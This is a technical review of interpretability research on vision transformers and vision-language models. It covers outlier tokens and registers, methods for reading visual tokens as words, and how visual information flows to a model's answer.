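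Other researchers adapted the decomposition to other encoders. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends it to vision transformers whose attention covers only parts of the image at a time, for which the simple sum does not work directly. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) studies convolutional CLIP models like the one in which Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons. These models have few attention heads, so each head mixes several concepts, and the paper analyses pairs of neurons and heads rather than heads alone.

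### Background patches that hold global information

Grouping the terms by position instead of by head gives a map of which patches contribute to a description. For one photograph, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France". Gandelsman and colleagues also used these maps to separate objects from their backgrounds. The maps classified 75% of pixels correctly, compared with 70% for the best earlier method they tested.

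A map like this shows which positions the class token takes information from. That information describes those parts of the picture only if each token still describes its own patch when the late layers use it, which is far from true for some tokens.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. Most of the vectors it output for image patches had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.4% exceeded 150, and these outliers were typically about ten times as long as the rest. They tended to lie in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after about a third of training. Similar outliers also appeared in CLIP models trained on public data.

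The researchers trained probes on single tokens to compare outliers with ordinary ones:

| Probe's task | Ordinary token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet category of the image | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

Outlier tokens hold less information than ordinary tokens about their own location and much more about some properties of the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models store global information in redundant patches. But ordinary tokens also describe much more than their own patch. One chosen at random is enough to pick the right category out of a thousand in two thirds of cases (last row).

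Ablating only the tokens on an object does not remove any information about it stored in outlier tokens elsewhere. In a VLM, outliers can enter the language model's sequence with the other visual tokens, where researchers can ablate them to test what they contribute.

Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch. The model learns to use them during training and discards them at its output. With registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. Registers also raised the share of objects that a label-free method could locate from DINOv2's patch vectors, from 35% to 55%. On a CLIP model, the same method did slightly worse with registers, even though the outliers were gone.

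How common outliers are also depends on the definition. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff by looking at the distribution of norms in their model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the top 2% of tokens in each model as outliers, so every model has them by definition.

### How outlier tokens arise

The class token gives outliers an unusually large share of its attention. Researchers call a token an attention sink when it attracts this much attention, often despite having little relevant content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reviews several interpretations, including one that treats the very large values inside such tokens as a nearly constant bias that the attention layers need, whatever the image. The probe results show that outliers also carry information specific to the image. Both could be true if a few large, stable values give a token's vector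 its length while its other values vary with the image. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find the features in CLIP's outliers that carry the global information.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in one CLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6. These neurons were highly active at every outlier position and inactive almost everywhere else. The researchers could move the outliers anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart, by copying the neurons' activity to new positions and setting it to zero at the original ones. When they moved the outliers to an extra token outside the image, that token worked much like a trained register, and the model's accuracy on ImageNet did not fall.

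Setting the neurons to zero lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model's accuracy depends on having the outliers somewhere, though not on any particular patch. Jiang and colleagues also moved outliers onto patches with misleading text, which made CLIP less prone to errors caused by that text. This is further evidence that a token loses its local content when it becomes an outlier.

Those neurons explain how the norms grow, but not how global information reaches a background patch. Ma, Garg and Lucey reported in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (November 2026) that much of this information comes from the class token. Attention in a vision transformer runs in both directions, so patches can take information from the class token as well as supply it. In a DINOv2 model, background patches that later became sinks first gave the class token an unusually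 large share of their attention, peaking at 40% in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

To test whether the first step causes the others, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention any patch could give the class token and redistributed the rest among the patches. The average norm of the affected tokens fell steadily as the limit tightened:

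| Maximum attention to the class token | Average norm of affected tokens |
|---|---|
| No limit | 523 |
| 0.3 | 354 |
| 0.2 | 289 |
| 0.1 | 173 |
| 0 | 124 |

Ordinary background tokens had a norm of about 50 throughout. Fully blocking the connection also reduced the class token's attention to the affected tokens by about 60%, although the researchers had not changed that attention directly. This is good evidence that reading from the class token contributes to the outliers. It is probably not the whole cause, since the affected tokens still had more than twice the norm of ordinary ones. Information that patches take from the class token might activate the neurons that Jiang and colleagues found, in which case the two findings would describe successive steps of one process.

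Ma and colleagues add a mathematical argument based on a simplified transformer that has no MLPs and in which the class token keeps a fixed direction. If every patch gives at least a share ε of its attention to the class token, each layer multiplies the largest difference between a patch and the class token, relative to the class token's norm, by at most 1 − ε/2. All patches therefore gradually become more like the class token. The argument does not explain why only some patches become outliers or why their norms grow.

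### Circuits from colours to concepts

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attempts to trace whole circuits through CLIP and DINOv2, rather than separate parts such as labelled heads and outlier neurons. The aim was to learn how an encoder recognises an abstract concept such as "angry", which has no visible form of its own. The hypothesis was that the encoder relies on concrete cues, such as fire or an upset face.

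They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and trained a transcoder for each MLP layer. They then started from the model's score for the concept and worked backwards, estimating the influence of each earlier feature s on each later feature t as

A(s → t) = a(s) × ∂a(t)/∂a(s)

where a is a feature's activation. Influence is large when the earlier feature is strongly active and the later one is sensitive to it. Keeping only positive influences gives a network of paths from the image to the score.

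In CLIP, features for colours and simple shapes made up the largest share of features in every layer, while the share for objects, text and abstract ideas grew with depth. CLIP processed icons consisting mainly of a written word through a different route, from simple visual features to features for text. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which is consistent with DINOv2 learning without captions.

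Most of the influence passed through early and middle layers. Gandelsman and colleagues had found that the last four attention layers matter most, but they measured only what each layer adds directly to the output. An early feature can also have a large influence through later layers, so the two results do not conflict.

To test the circuits, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features on the strongest paths. Disturbing the features that carried half of the measured influence cut the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold at one of the higher noise levels, while disturbing random features had almost no effect. However, the circuits are incomplete. A circuit's features alone did not restore the model's score, and the researchers also had to add back 3 to 4% of the features outside it.

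The features' labels are less certain than their influence. GPT-5-nano supplied the vocabulary and recorded which concepts appeared in each icon. Ding and colleagues chose labels for the features by how well their activity correlated with those records, and for each icon they excluded any label that did not apply to it. This kept features from receiving labels that were obviously wrong for the picture, which makes the paths look more sensible than they might otherwise.

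In a partial check, human annotators saw a specific relation between the concrete cue and the abstract concept in 75% of the links they could agree on, compared with 23% when the researchers paired cues with the wrong concepts. All this evidence comes from icons, which people design to convey a concept with a few conventional cues, so photographs may not produce such orderly paths.

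## What do visual tokens carry, and can they be read as words?

Neo and colleagues designed ablation experiments to test which visual tokens carry most of the information about an object, such as a bus, to the language model in LLaVA-1.5. These could be the tokens for the patches that show the bus, or a few outlier background tokens that describe the whole picture.

### Where the information about an object is

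They measured the damage by asking LLaVA-1.5 to describe each image, asking it whether the object was present, and, for 100 hand-picked photographs, asking questions such as "What is on the bed?" Ablating an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours removed the object from 72% of descriptions, turned 51% of the correct "yes" answers into "no", and made 87% of the correct answers to questions about the hand-picked photographs wrong. Ablating 40 random tokens changed none of these answers.

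Neo and colleagues ablated the outlier tokens, whose norms differed from the average by more than two standard deviations (about three per image). This removed the object from 5% of descriptions and caused errors in 3% of the answers to the questions, hardly more than ablating five random tokens did (0% and 1%). LLaVA-1.5 evidently does not rely on outliers to identify an object. It might still use them for properties of the whole scene, which these questions did not cover.

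The figures for LLaVA-1.5 may come from far fewer images than the 4,318 in the dataset. All the published percentages for its descriptions are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which would be unlikely with thousands of images. However, the effect was even larger in a second model, LLaVA-Phi, where the same ablation removed the object from 83% of descriptions and made 96% of the answers wrong.

Many of the other tokens contribute very little. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, grouped visual tokens by similarity at the point where they enter the language model. About 40% of the tokens belonged to groups that looked nearly the same in every image. Some of these were attention sinks, including CLIP's outliers, but most were what they call dead tokens, which receive little attention and make up about 30% of all visual tokens. Removing the dead tokens from LLaVA-1.5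 raised its average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Removing the sinks made no difference.

Fan and colleagues conclude that CLIP's outliers are placeholders with no information about the particular image. When they averaged the outliers within each image, the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths). This seems to contradict Darcet and colleagues, who could often use a probe to identify what an image showed from a single outlier. Both results can be true if outliers share a few very large values, which dominate cosine similarity, and differ in the smaller ones. Removing the outliers shows that LLaVA-1.5 can do without them on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that they contain no information.

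### Three sets of reference vectors

Ablation locates information without describing it. To describe it, researchers look for words whose vectors resemble a visual token. Krojer and colleagues point out that the common methods are all versions of one search. Each starts from a collection of reference vectors with words attached, scores the hidden state against every one of them, and returns the words with the highest scores. What differs is mainly the collection:

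| Method | Reference vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | The model's input vectors, one per vocabulary entry | Cosine similarity |
| Logit lens | The vectors in the model's output layer, one per vocabulary entry | Dot product |
| LatentLens | Stored hidden states of words in real phrases, from several layers | Cosine similarity |

The logit lens is the oldest of the three in general use. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it for language models in 2020. For an intermediate hidden state h, the formula is:

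logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here W_U is the output layer's matrix and norm is the model's last normalisation step. Neo and colleagues applied this formula to every visual token in LLaVA-1.5, using 170 photographs each containing a large object. In the best layer for each image, the top word was the object's class name for 23.7% of the object's tokens. That layer was on average the 26th of 33, counting the input as a layer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, tested on 253 images, the figure was 6.5%, again in a late layer.

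Picking the best layer for each image inflates these numbers, but counting only exact class names lowers them. For example, tokens on a patterned sweater decoded to "swe", "diam" and "cross", apparently fragments of "sweater" and "diamond" and a description of the pattern. Neo and colleagues were surprised that the method worked at all. A language model learns to predict the next word from each text token's hidden state, but LLaVA is not trained to predict anything at the image positions.

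Even so, models can still predict the next word at image patches, as they do in text. Krojer and colleagues tested images containing written words and found that the logit lens could return "potato", a plausible next word, for a patch showing "couch". A word from this lens may therefore describe what would follow a patch's content instead of the content itself. The output layer is also designed for final hidden states, so poor results in early layers are hard to interpret.

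Fan and colleagues used an embedding lens to avoid that problem. Across several models, it recovered more object labels than the logit lens in early and middle layers. But only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's bounding box had the object's label among their nearest words at the input, and about 10% did after layer 7. Another limitation is that a word has the same input vector in every sentence, so the vector for "stories" cannot distinguish the floors of a building from tales.

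A word's hidden state can reflect which sense of the word is meant, because attention has brought in information from the surrounding words. To build LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues ran about three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored the hidden states of their words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. They then compared each visual token with the stored states from all eight layers. One visual token on a building matched "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. The researchers examined 50 successful matches by hand and found that the words before the matched word improved the description in 64% of cases and were misleading in 8%.

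### How much LatentLens can read

The comparison covered the nine models with newly trained adapters and six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5. GPT-5 judged each token using the image, with a box around the patch and its neighbours, and the five best words from one method. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one word described something in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image. LatentLens scored 68%, the embedding lens 32% and the logit lens 24%.

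The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves to check GPT-5's judgments. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

One fitting word in five is a lenient standard, so even an uninformative token could pass by chance. Results from early in training give a rough estimate of how often this happens. After 100 of 12,000 training steps, when one of the adapters had learned very little, LatentLens found 12% of tokens interpretable, compared with 71% at the end. Most of the 68% is therefore probably not due to chance. Most of the successful descriptions were also words for something visible in the box.

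Krojer and colleagues then varied the training of one model to test what makes visual tokens readable. Replacing the three-layer adapter with a single matrix changed the score by only 0.2 points, so a linear map is enough to align image vectors with language. Training the model to answer only "top" or "bottom" to questions about an object's location lowered the score by 34 points, and the remaining readable words were mostly generic, such as "background". Readable tokens seem to depend on training the adapter to produce descriptions, not just on connecting an encoder to a language model.

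The words are less stable than the score. When the researchers retrained the same adapter from a different random start, an average of only 2.5 of the five nearest words stayed the same, although the new ones had similar meanings. A LatentLens description is better understood as a token's approximate meaning than as the one word the token stands for.

### Hub neighbours

Some existing models at first looked much harder to read. Molmo-7B-D averaged 86%, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B averaged 33 to 35%, with sharp drops in some layers. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to hub neighbours, a few stored text vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens regardless of the image.

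Hubs can arise when all visual tokens share a large common component. Any text vector that happens to point the same way then scores well against all of them, and the differences between patches hardly count. The correction rescales each dimension separately:

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the value in that dimension and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. The researchers computed these separately for visual tokens and for text, using inputs outside the test set. After rescaling, between roughly 50 and 80% of tokens were interpretable at every layer in the two large models and in Qwen2-VL-7B, which had also shown a drop.

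The low scores therefore came from how similarity was measured, and they are not evidence that larger models store images less readably. The overall figure of 68% appears to use the original scores, so it probably understates what can be read with LatentLens. But the correction was applied only to LatentLens. A fair comparison on these three models would also need to rescale the embedding lens, which relies on cosine similarity too.

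### Why new visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens searches all layers, so it can also show which stage of text processing a visual token most resembles. In most of the models, the nearest neighbours of visual tokens at the input came from much later layers, often 8 to 16, rather than from the expected input layer. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap.

Their explanation starts with how differently text and images enter the model. A word enters as a vector from a lookup table, and the early layers add information about its meaning in the sentence. An image patch has already been through an encoder that relates it to the rest of the picture, so it enters more like a word that has already gone through several layers. Adapter training allows this because it rewards good captions without requiring the adapter's output to resemble input word vectors.

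Visual tokens also change less than text tokens as they pass through the language model's layers. In the nine models with frozen language models, a visual token's cosine similarity to its starting vector often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while a text token's often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

Vector length helps explain the difference. Each layer adds a vector to the hidden state, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a hidden state of length 1 changes its direction by 45 degrees, but adding it to a hidden state of length 100 changes the direction by about half a degree. The vectors for visual tokens are often ten to a hundred times as long as those for text tokens. When Fan and colleagues shrank the visual vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers transformed them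 much as they transform text, and the model's understanding of images got worse.

If the early layers do little for visual tokens, the tokens should be able to skip them. Fan and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the visual tokens joined the language model at a later layer. Joining at layer 5 gave an average score of 53.3, slightly above the normal model's 52.7. Joining at layer 10 gave 51.3, so the layers in between contribute something.

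Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, report a more dramatic result from PaliGemma-3B. They copied hidden states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17, the last three. Doing this at the image positions barely changed the output (a KL divergence of 0.20, where 0 means identical predictions), while doing it at the text positions changed it greatly (34.23). This is weak evidence that visual tokens undergo little or no transformation, though they treat it as proof. The image information needed for the output may already have reached the text positions by layer 15, in which case changing the visual tokens would have little effect however much they had been transformed. The text positions also include the one from which the model predicts the next word, so overwriting them is bound to disrupt the output.

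The size of the leap varies between models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, new visual tokens most resembled text from layer 4 and changed considerably afterwards. Hubs may also have distorted the pattern in the models they affected, because each hub comes from one layer and adds to that layer's count.

### Does alignment begin early or late?

An earlier experiment seemed to show that visual tokens do not fit the language model's representations until late in the network. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and trained only a linear adapter between them. Because the language model was unchanged, they could examine it with sparse autoencoders that others had already trained on its activations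 for text. If a visual token consists of features that the model uses for language, such an autoencoder should be able to reconstruct it from a few of those features.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how badly an autoencoder rebuilt the visual tokens at each layer and how many features it needed. They also took the three most active features, after excluding very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. They concluded that image and language are misaligned in the early layers.

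Much of this is compatible with LatentLens. Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens with text from the *same* layer, whereas LatentLens allows a match with any layer. If a visual token entering the language model already resembles text from the middle layers, an autoencoder trained on text from layer 2 should reconstruct it poorly, and reconstruction should improve as the token reaches the layers whose text it resembles. Both studies suggest that visual tokens match a language model's middle-layer text representations better than its early ones.

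The two studies disagree about what a poor fit in the early layers means. Venhoff and colleagues take it to mean that the visual content has not yet become language features, while Krojer and colleagues can already describe that content in words at the input. The depths also differ somewhat, since layer 18 of 26 is proportionally later than layers 8 to 16 of around 30. Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. The reconstruction error was a squared distance not adjusted for vector length, so unusually long vectors can produce large errors even when their direction fits well. Requiring a strong match among three features for the whole image is also a stricter test than requiring one related word among five for a single patch.

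Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, because they also compared image and text within the same layer. They recorded the hidden state for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image until its hidden states at that layer pointed in the same direction. If another model recognised Jupiter in the result, the text and image representations must have had something in common.

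When the question named the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons as early as layer 1. The seasons are easier to guess because there are only four. Without the hint, only the animals were reliably recognisable. The method searches for an image that fits the word, so it shows that early alignment is possible for some pictures but not how common it is in ordinary photographs. A failed search is weak evidence that no suitable image exists, because the search may have missed one.

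Subtracting the averages may explain some of the disagreement with Venhoff and colleagues. Like the correction for hubs, it removes what all words or all image patches have in common. Image and text vectors can occupy separate regions (the modality gap) even when the differences among image vectors resemble the differences among text vectors. Comparing the raw vectors will mostly measure the separation between the regions.

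### Does the readable content affect the answer?

Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the words LatentLens finds influence a model's answers. Some results suggest that a model does not always use what can be read from its tokens. Their models with the DINOv2 encoder had tokens about as readable as the others, but GPT-4o gave their captions an average of only 4.4 out of 10, against 6.8 for the models with CLIP or a similar encoder. Neo and colleagues sometimes found numbers in background tokens, possibly a count of the objects in the picture. Ablating those tokens did not change the description, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens afterwards, so the language model had probably produced them itself.

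The best evidence that readable content can matter comes from Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They looked for attention heads that transcribe words written in an image, and found that ablating the top 10% destroyed this ability in all four models they tested. When they forced the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers", so the heads evidently convert more than written text into words.

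Feucht and colleagues summed these heads' matrices into one matrix, L, which turns a hidden state into roughly what the heads would output if they attended to it. Applying L before the logit lens produced readable words from the input layer onwards. On the GPT-5 test, this method scored about the same as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. That comparison was made before the correction for hubs, which considerably raised LatentLens's score on LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

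The matrix can also run approximately in reverse, from a word to a direction v in the space of hidden states. To replace an ant with an iPod, the researchers edited the hidden state h at every image position and layer:

h* = h − λ v(ant) + α λ v(iPod), where λ = h · v(ant) / ‖v(ant)‖²

Here λ measures how much of the "ant" direction the state contains, so patches without an ant stay almost unchanged. α sets the strength of the replacement. After the edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a plant stem, with the reddish-brown finish of the original ant. Across 256 images, such edits changed the objects that the two Qwen3-VL models described while leaving much of the rest of the description intact. They worked better than edits using the output layer's word vectors.

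These directions can therefore change what a model describes. The edit worked best with α above 1 (the ant example used 4), which means adding the new concept more strongly than the old one had been present. A direction strengthened artificially can influence an answer even if the model makes little use of it at its normal strength.

A more telling test would compare the damage from removing readable tokens with that from removing unreadable ones. Krojer and colleagues tried this by zeroing about 30% of one kind or the other and looking at the captions. Some of the language models behaved strangely, and the researchers left the results out of their paper as too preliminary.

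## By what route does visual information reach the answer?

In LLaVA-1.5, visual information such as the colour of a bus can reach the last position, where the model computes its answer, by two routes. On the direct route, the last token attends to the visual tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question's tokens attend to the visual tokens, and the last token then attends to the question's tokens. Early experiments on similar models gave conflicting results about which route the models use.

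### The early experiments

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA factual questions about pictures, such as which city "this building" is in. They then replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model no longer needed the picture, and copied layer outputs back from the original run. Copying early-layer outputs at the replaced words did the most to restore the original answer. They also measured how much each position contributes to others through attention. In the first layer, the words referring to the building drew mainly on the last 36 or so of the 576 visual tokens. In layers 16 and 17, the last token drew on those words.

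This patching experiment could not have detected a direct route. The visual tokens come before the question, so their hidden states are identical in both runs and copying them changes nothing. Basu and colleagues also suggested that the last visual tokens might summarise the image. Neo and colleagues tested this by blocking the bottom row of visual tokens from attending to the others, and LLaVA-1.5's answers did not change. The language model evidently doesn't need to build a summary in that row to identify objects, although the image encoder could have put one there beforehand.

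Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used attention knockout on LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention between chosen tokens in nine neighbouring layers at a time. They tested six types of question about photographs, with an average of 920 examples per type. Stopping the last token from attending to the visual tokens hardly changed the probability of the correct answer, except for a slight effect in one question type. Stopping it from attending to the question's tokens lowered the probability by up to about 30%.

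Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability more, at two separate stages. Blocking around layers 0 to 4 lowered it by about 60% on average. Blocking around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% in four of the six question types and by less in the other two. The early loss came mostly from blocking patches outside the objects named in the question, and the later loss from blocking patches showing those objects. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the question's tokens receive general information about the scene and then details of the relevant objects, before the combined result passes to the last token.

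Kaduri and colleagues found that the tokens of even a generic request can hold much of an image's content. They asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 photographs and compared the objects it named with and without an attention knockout. They measured the match with an F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented objects and reached only about 0.8 even when a knockout had almost no effect. The score was 0.4 when the description's tokens could not attend to the visual tokens, so the model could still name prominent objects using information the request's tokens had taken from the image. The score was zero when the request's tokens could not attend to the image, even though the description's tokens still could.

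Neo and colleagues instead found evidence for the direct route. When they blocked LLaVA-1.5's last token from attending to an object's tokens and their neighbours, the model did worse.

### Patching the image, the question or the last token

In July 2026, Salazar and colleagues argued that models have both routes and that the task largely determines which one they use. They compared three tasks: recognising an object ("What is the person holding?"), locating it relative to another object, and locating it in the picture. They tested each task with both photographs and drawings of coloured shapes.

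They patched between images with different correct answers, replacing all the visual tokens, all the question's tokens, or the last token alone. In one version, they copied the question's tokens at every layer. The visual tokens then came from one picture and the question's tokens from another, and the answer showed which of the two the model followed. They also ran knockouts across all layers. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B were:

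| Task | Images | Answers that followed the question's tokens | Accuracy change, last token blocked from image (points) | Accuracy change, question blocked from image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | 3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations | Drawings | 98% | 0 | −10.5 |
| Relations | Photographs | 91% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localisation | Drawings | 0% | 0 | 0 |
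| Localisation | Photographs | 90% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

In recognition, 97% of the answers on photographs followed the visual tokens, although this figure comes from only 61 pairs. Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. Copying the question's tokens had no effect at any layer, while copying the visual tokens changed the answer even deep in the network. For relations, the tokens where patching had an effect shifted from the visual tokens to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and then to the last token.

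In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar shift from visual tokens to text tokens. They asked whether one object was to the left or right of another, and swapped hidden states between photographs and their mirror images. Swapping the states of the visual tokens changed the answer only in early layers, while swapping those of the text tokens had a growing effect in later layers. Swapping only the states of the words that name the objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers, so those words appear to carry the objects' positions there.

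For localisation, Qwen3-VL-4B relied on the visual tokens when the image was a drawing and mostly on the question's tokens when it was a photograph. InternVL3.5-4B behaved similarly, but LLaVA-1.5 used the text-mediated route for drawings as well.

The prompt can also change the route. When it listed the permitted answers, Qwen3-VL-4B shifted towards the text-mediated route for recognition, and copying the question's tokens in the middle layers now often changed the answer. Accuracy was about the same with and without the list, so the shift doesn't simply reflect a harder task. Listing the answers did not change the main route for the other two tasks, and rephrasing the questions did not change it for any of the three.

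In these experiments, Salazar and colleagues did not patch or block the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some of those tokens come after the question and can attend to the image, so some of the apparent direct reading could be information relayed through them.

### Why a knockout can mislead

Patching indicates that Qwen3-VL-4B recognises objects by the direct route, yet blocking that route did not lower its accuracy. The model can apparently use the information in the question's tokens instead. The noise-image experiment supports this explanation, because the model named every drawn shape and most photographed objects from the question's tokens alone. When the visual tokens and the question's tokens contain conflicting information about an object, however, the model normally follows the visual tokens.

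Knocking out a connection without doing harm is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use it. Salazar and colleagues recommend patching between real images to find the normal route, knocking out connections to test whether that route is necessary, and using a corrupted image to test whether the other route is sufficient.

The fallback works much better in one direction than in the other. Blocking the question's tokens from the image lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on relations in photographs by 35 points, so direct reading did not make up for the loss. The result for LLaVA-1.5 is harder to explain. The same knockout lowered its recognition of drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same score it gets without an image, although patching had suggested that it too recognises objects by the direct route.

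One possible explanation is that the last token needs something from the question's tokens before it can read the image, such as the general scene information that Zhang and colleagues found in the earliest layers. Patching between two drawings of single shapes would miss such information, because it would be much the same in both drawings. This explanation would also fit the zero score that Kaduri and colleagues obtained. But the knockout may instead disrupt the model, and the published experiments don't separate these possibilities.

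Differences in tasks and methods explain some of the conflict between the early studies. Of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used, three name two possible answers, and one of those three also asks about spatial relations. Both features favour the text-mediated route. The only question type with a slight direct effect offers no choice of answers. Their evidence that the question's tokens matter holds up, but blocking the direct route would also have a small effect if the model could fall back on another route, so the result cannot rule out direct reading.

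Neo and colleagues asked open questions about objects, for which Salazar and colleagues also found direct reading. Qwen3-VL-4B lost no accuracy on questions from the same set when its last token could not attend to the image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 lost a third of its performance. LLaVA-1.5 may have a weaker fallback when direct reading is blocked. The knockouts also differed. Neo and colleagues blocked only the object's surroundings, so the last token could still read the rest of the picture, which might have favoured a wrong answer.

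*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) divides the information that predicts the answer into a part that only the visual side supplies, a part that only the language side supplies, and a part that needs both. In all six tasks, LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual part shrank with depth and its language part grew sharply in late layers. This fits the text-mediated route, but the same caution applies, because the model may not use the information that predicts the answer at a given layer.

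Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) extended knockouts to video in *From Vision to Language*. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, both with 7 billion parameters, each received 16 frames and two Italian sentences to choose between. The sentences differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. The researchers blocked different parts of the prompt from attending to the video at every layer, then compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences.

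Preventing either the instruction to choose a description or the response from attending to the video had little effect on questions about space or causes. Blocking the two candidate sentences in the same way lowered accuracy more. Blocking all of the user's text reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on causal questions from 81% to about 66%, close to the 62% it achieved without any video. The response could still attend to the video, but this added little accuracy.

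Testa and colleagues conclude that the models get visual information from the candidate sentences and not directly from the video. The large losses support the claim that the models rely on the sentences. The small effect of blocking the response is weaker evidence that they don't use the video directly, because it could again be due to a fallback. The task also lists the possible answers, and listing them pushed Qwen3-VL-4B towards the text-mediated route in recognition.

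Questions about the order of events gave a less regular pattern, but little can be inferred from them about routes because accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. It was 43 to 44% with the video and 38 to 39% without it. This was partly due to a bias against particular words. When the correct sentence contained "while", Qwen2.5-VL preferred it only 13% of the time.

### When text comes before the image

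In all the image experiments described so far, information moves from the image to the text. If the text comes first, the visual tokens can attend to it, so their hidden states can depend on the user's question. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that a relevant text prefix made the language model's image representations more useful for outlining objects and for matching points between images, but random or incorrect prefixes did not help.

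In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a question followed by a drawing of three coloured shapes, then trained probes to tell from a shape's visual tokens whether the question was about that shape. For "What shape is left of the green square?", the probe had to pick out the shape to the left of the square. Accuracy was near chance in early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when the preceding text was empty or described shapes without asking about one.

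To test whether the model uses this marking, the researchers averaged the difference between a shape's hidden states when it was the target and when it was not. Adding this vector to another shape's tokens, and subtracting it from the target's where necessary, changed the answer in about 60% of counting questions and almost all yes/no and spatial ones. Random vectors of the same length did worse. Vectors from one task mostly worked on the others, and vectors from drawings also worked on photographs. The direction seems to represent something like "this is the object in question" for any object.

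The text also changed how strongly the tokens represented particular properties. Asking the model to focus on shape or colour strengthened the direction for that property of each object. In spatial questions, the directions for the target's shape and colour strengthened in late layers, several layers after the probe could identify it as the target. When Song and colleagues froze the target's tokens from a given layer onwards, the model's preference for the correct colour over the other object's colour weakened. But freezing stops all further processing at those positions, so preventing the colour direction from strengthening may account for only part of the effect.

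Putting the question before the image also prevents the question's tokens from attending to the image, so they cannot pass on information about it. Qwen2.5-VL still answered 99% of the spatial questions correctly before any intervention. Relational questions therefore apparently do not require the text-mediated route when the visual tokens have access to the question, although words placed after the image could still relay visual information. Repeating the patching experiments of Salazar and colleagues with the same questions before and after the image would allow a direct comparison.

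### What decides the route?

Salazar and colleagues suggest that direct reading is enough when the model only has to look up a property, and that information passes through the question's tokens when the model must find the right object or combine several pieces of information. This would explain why localisation changed between the drawings, which contained a single shape, and photographs, which usually contain other objects. But the two also differ in texture, background and familiarity, and the researchers did not add distracting shapes to the drawings to separate these factors. The suggestion also does not explain why LLaVA-1.5 used the text-mediated route for a single shape.

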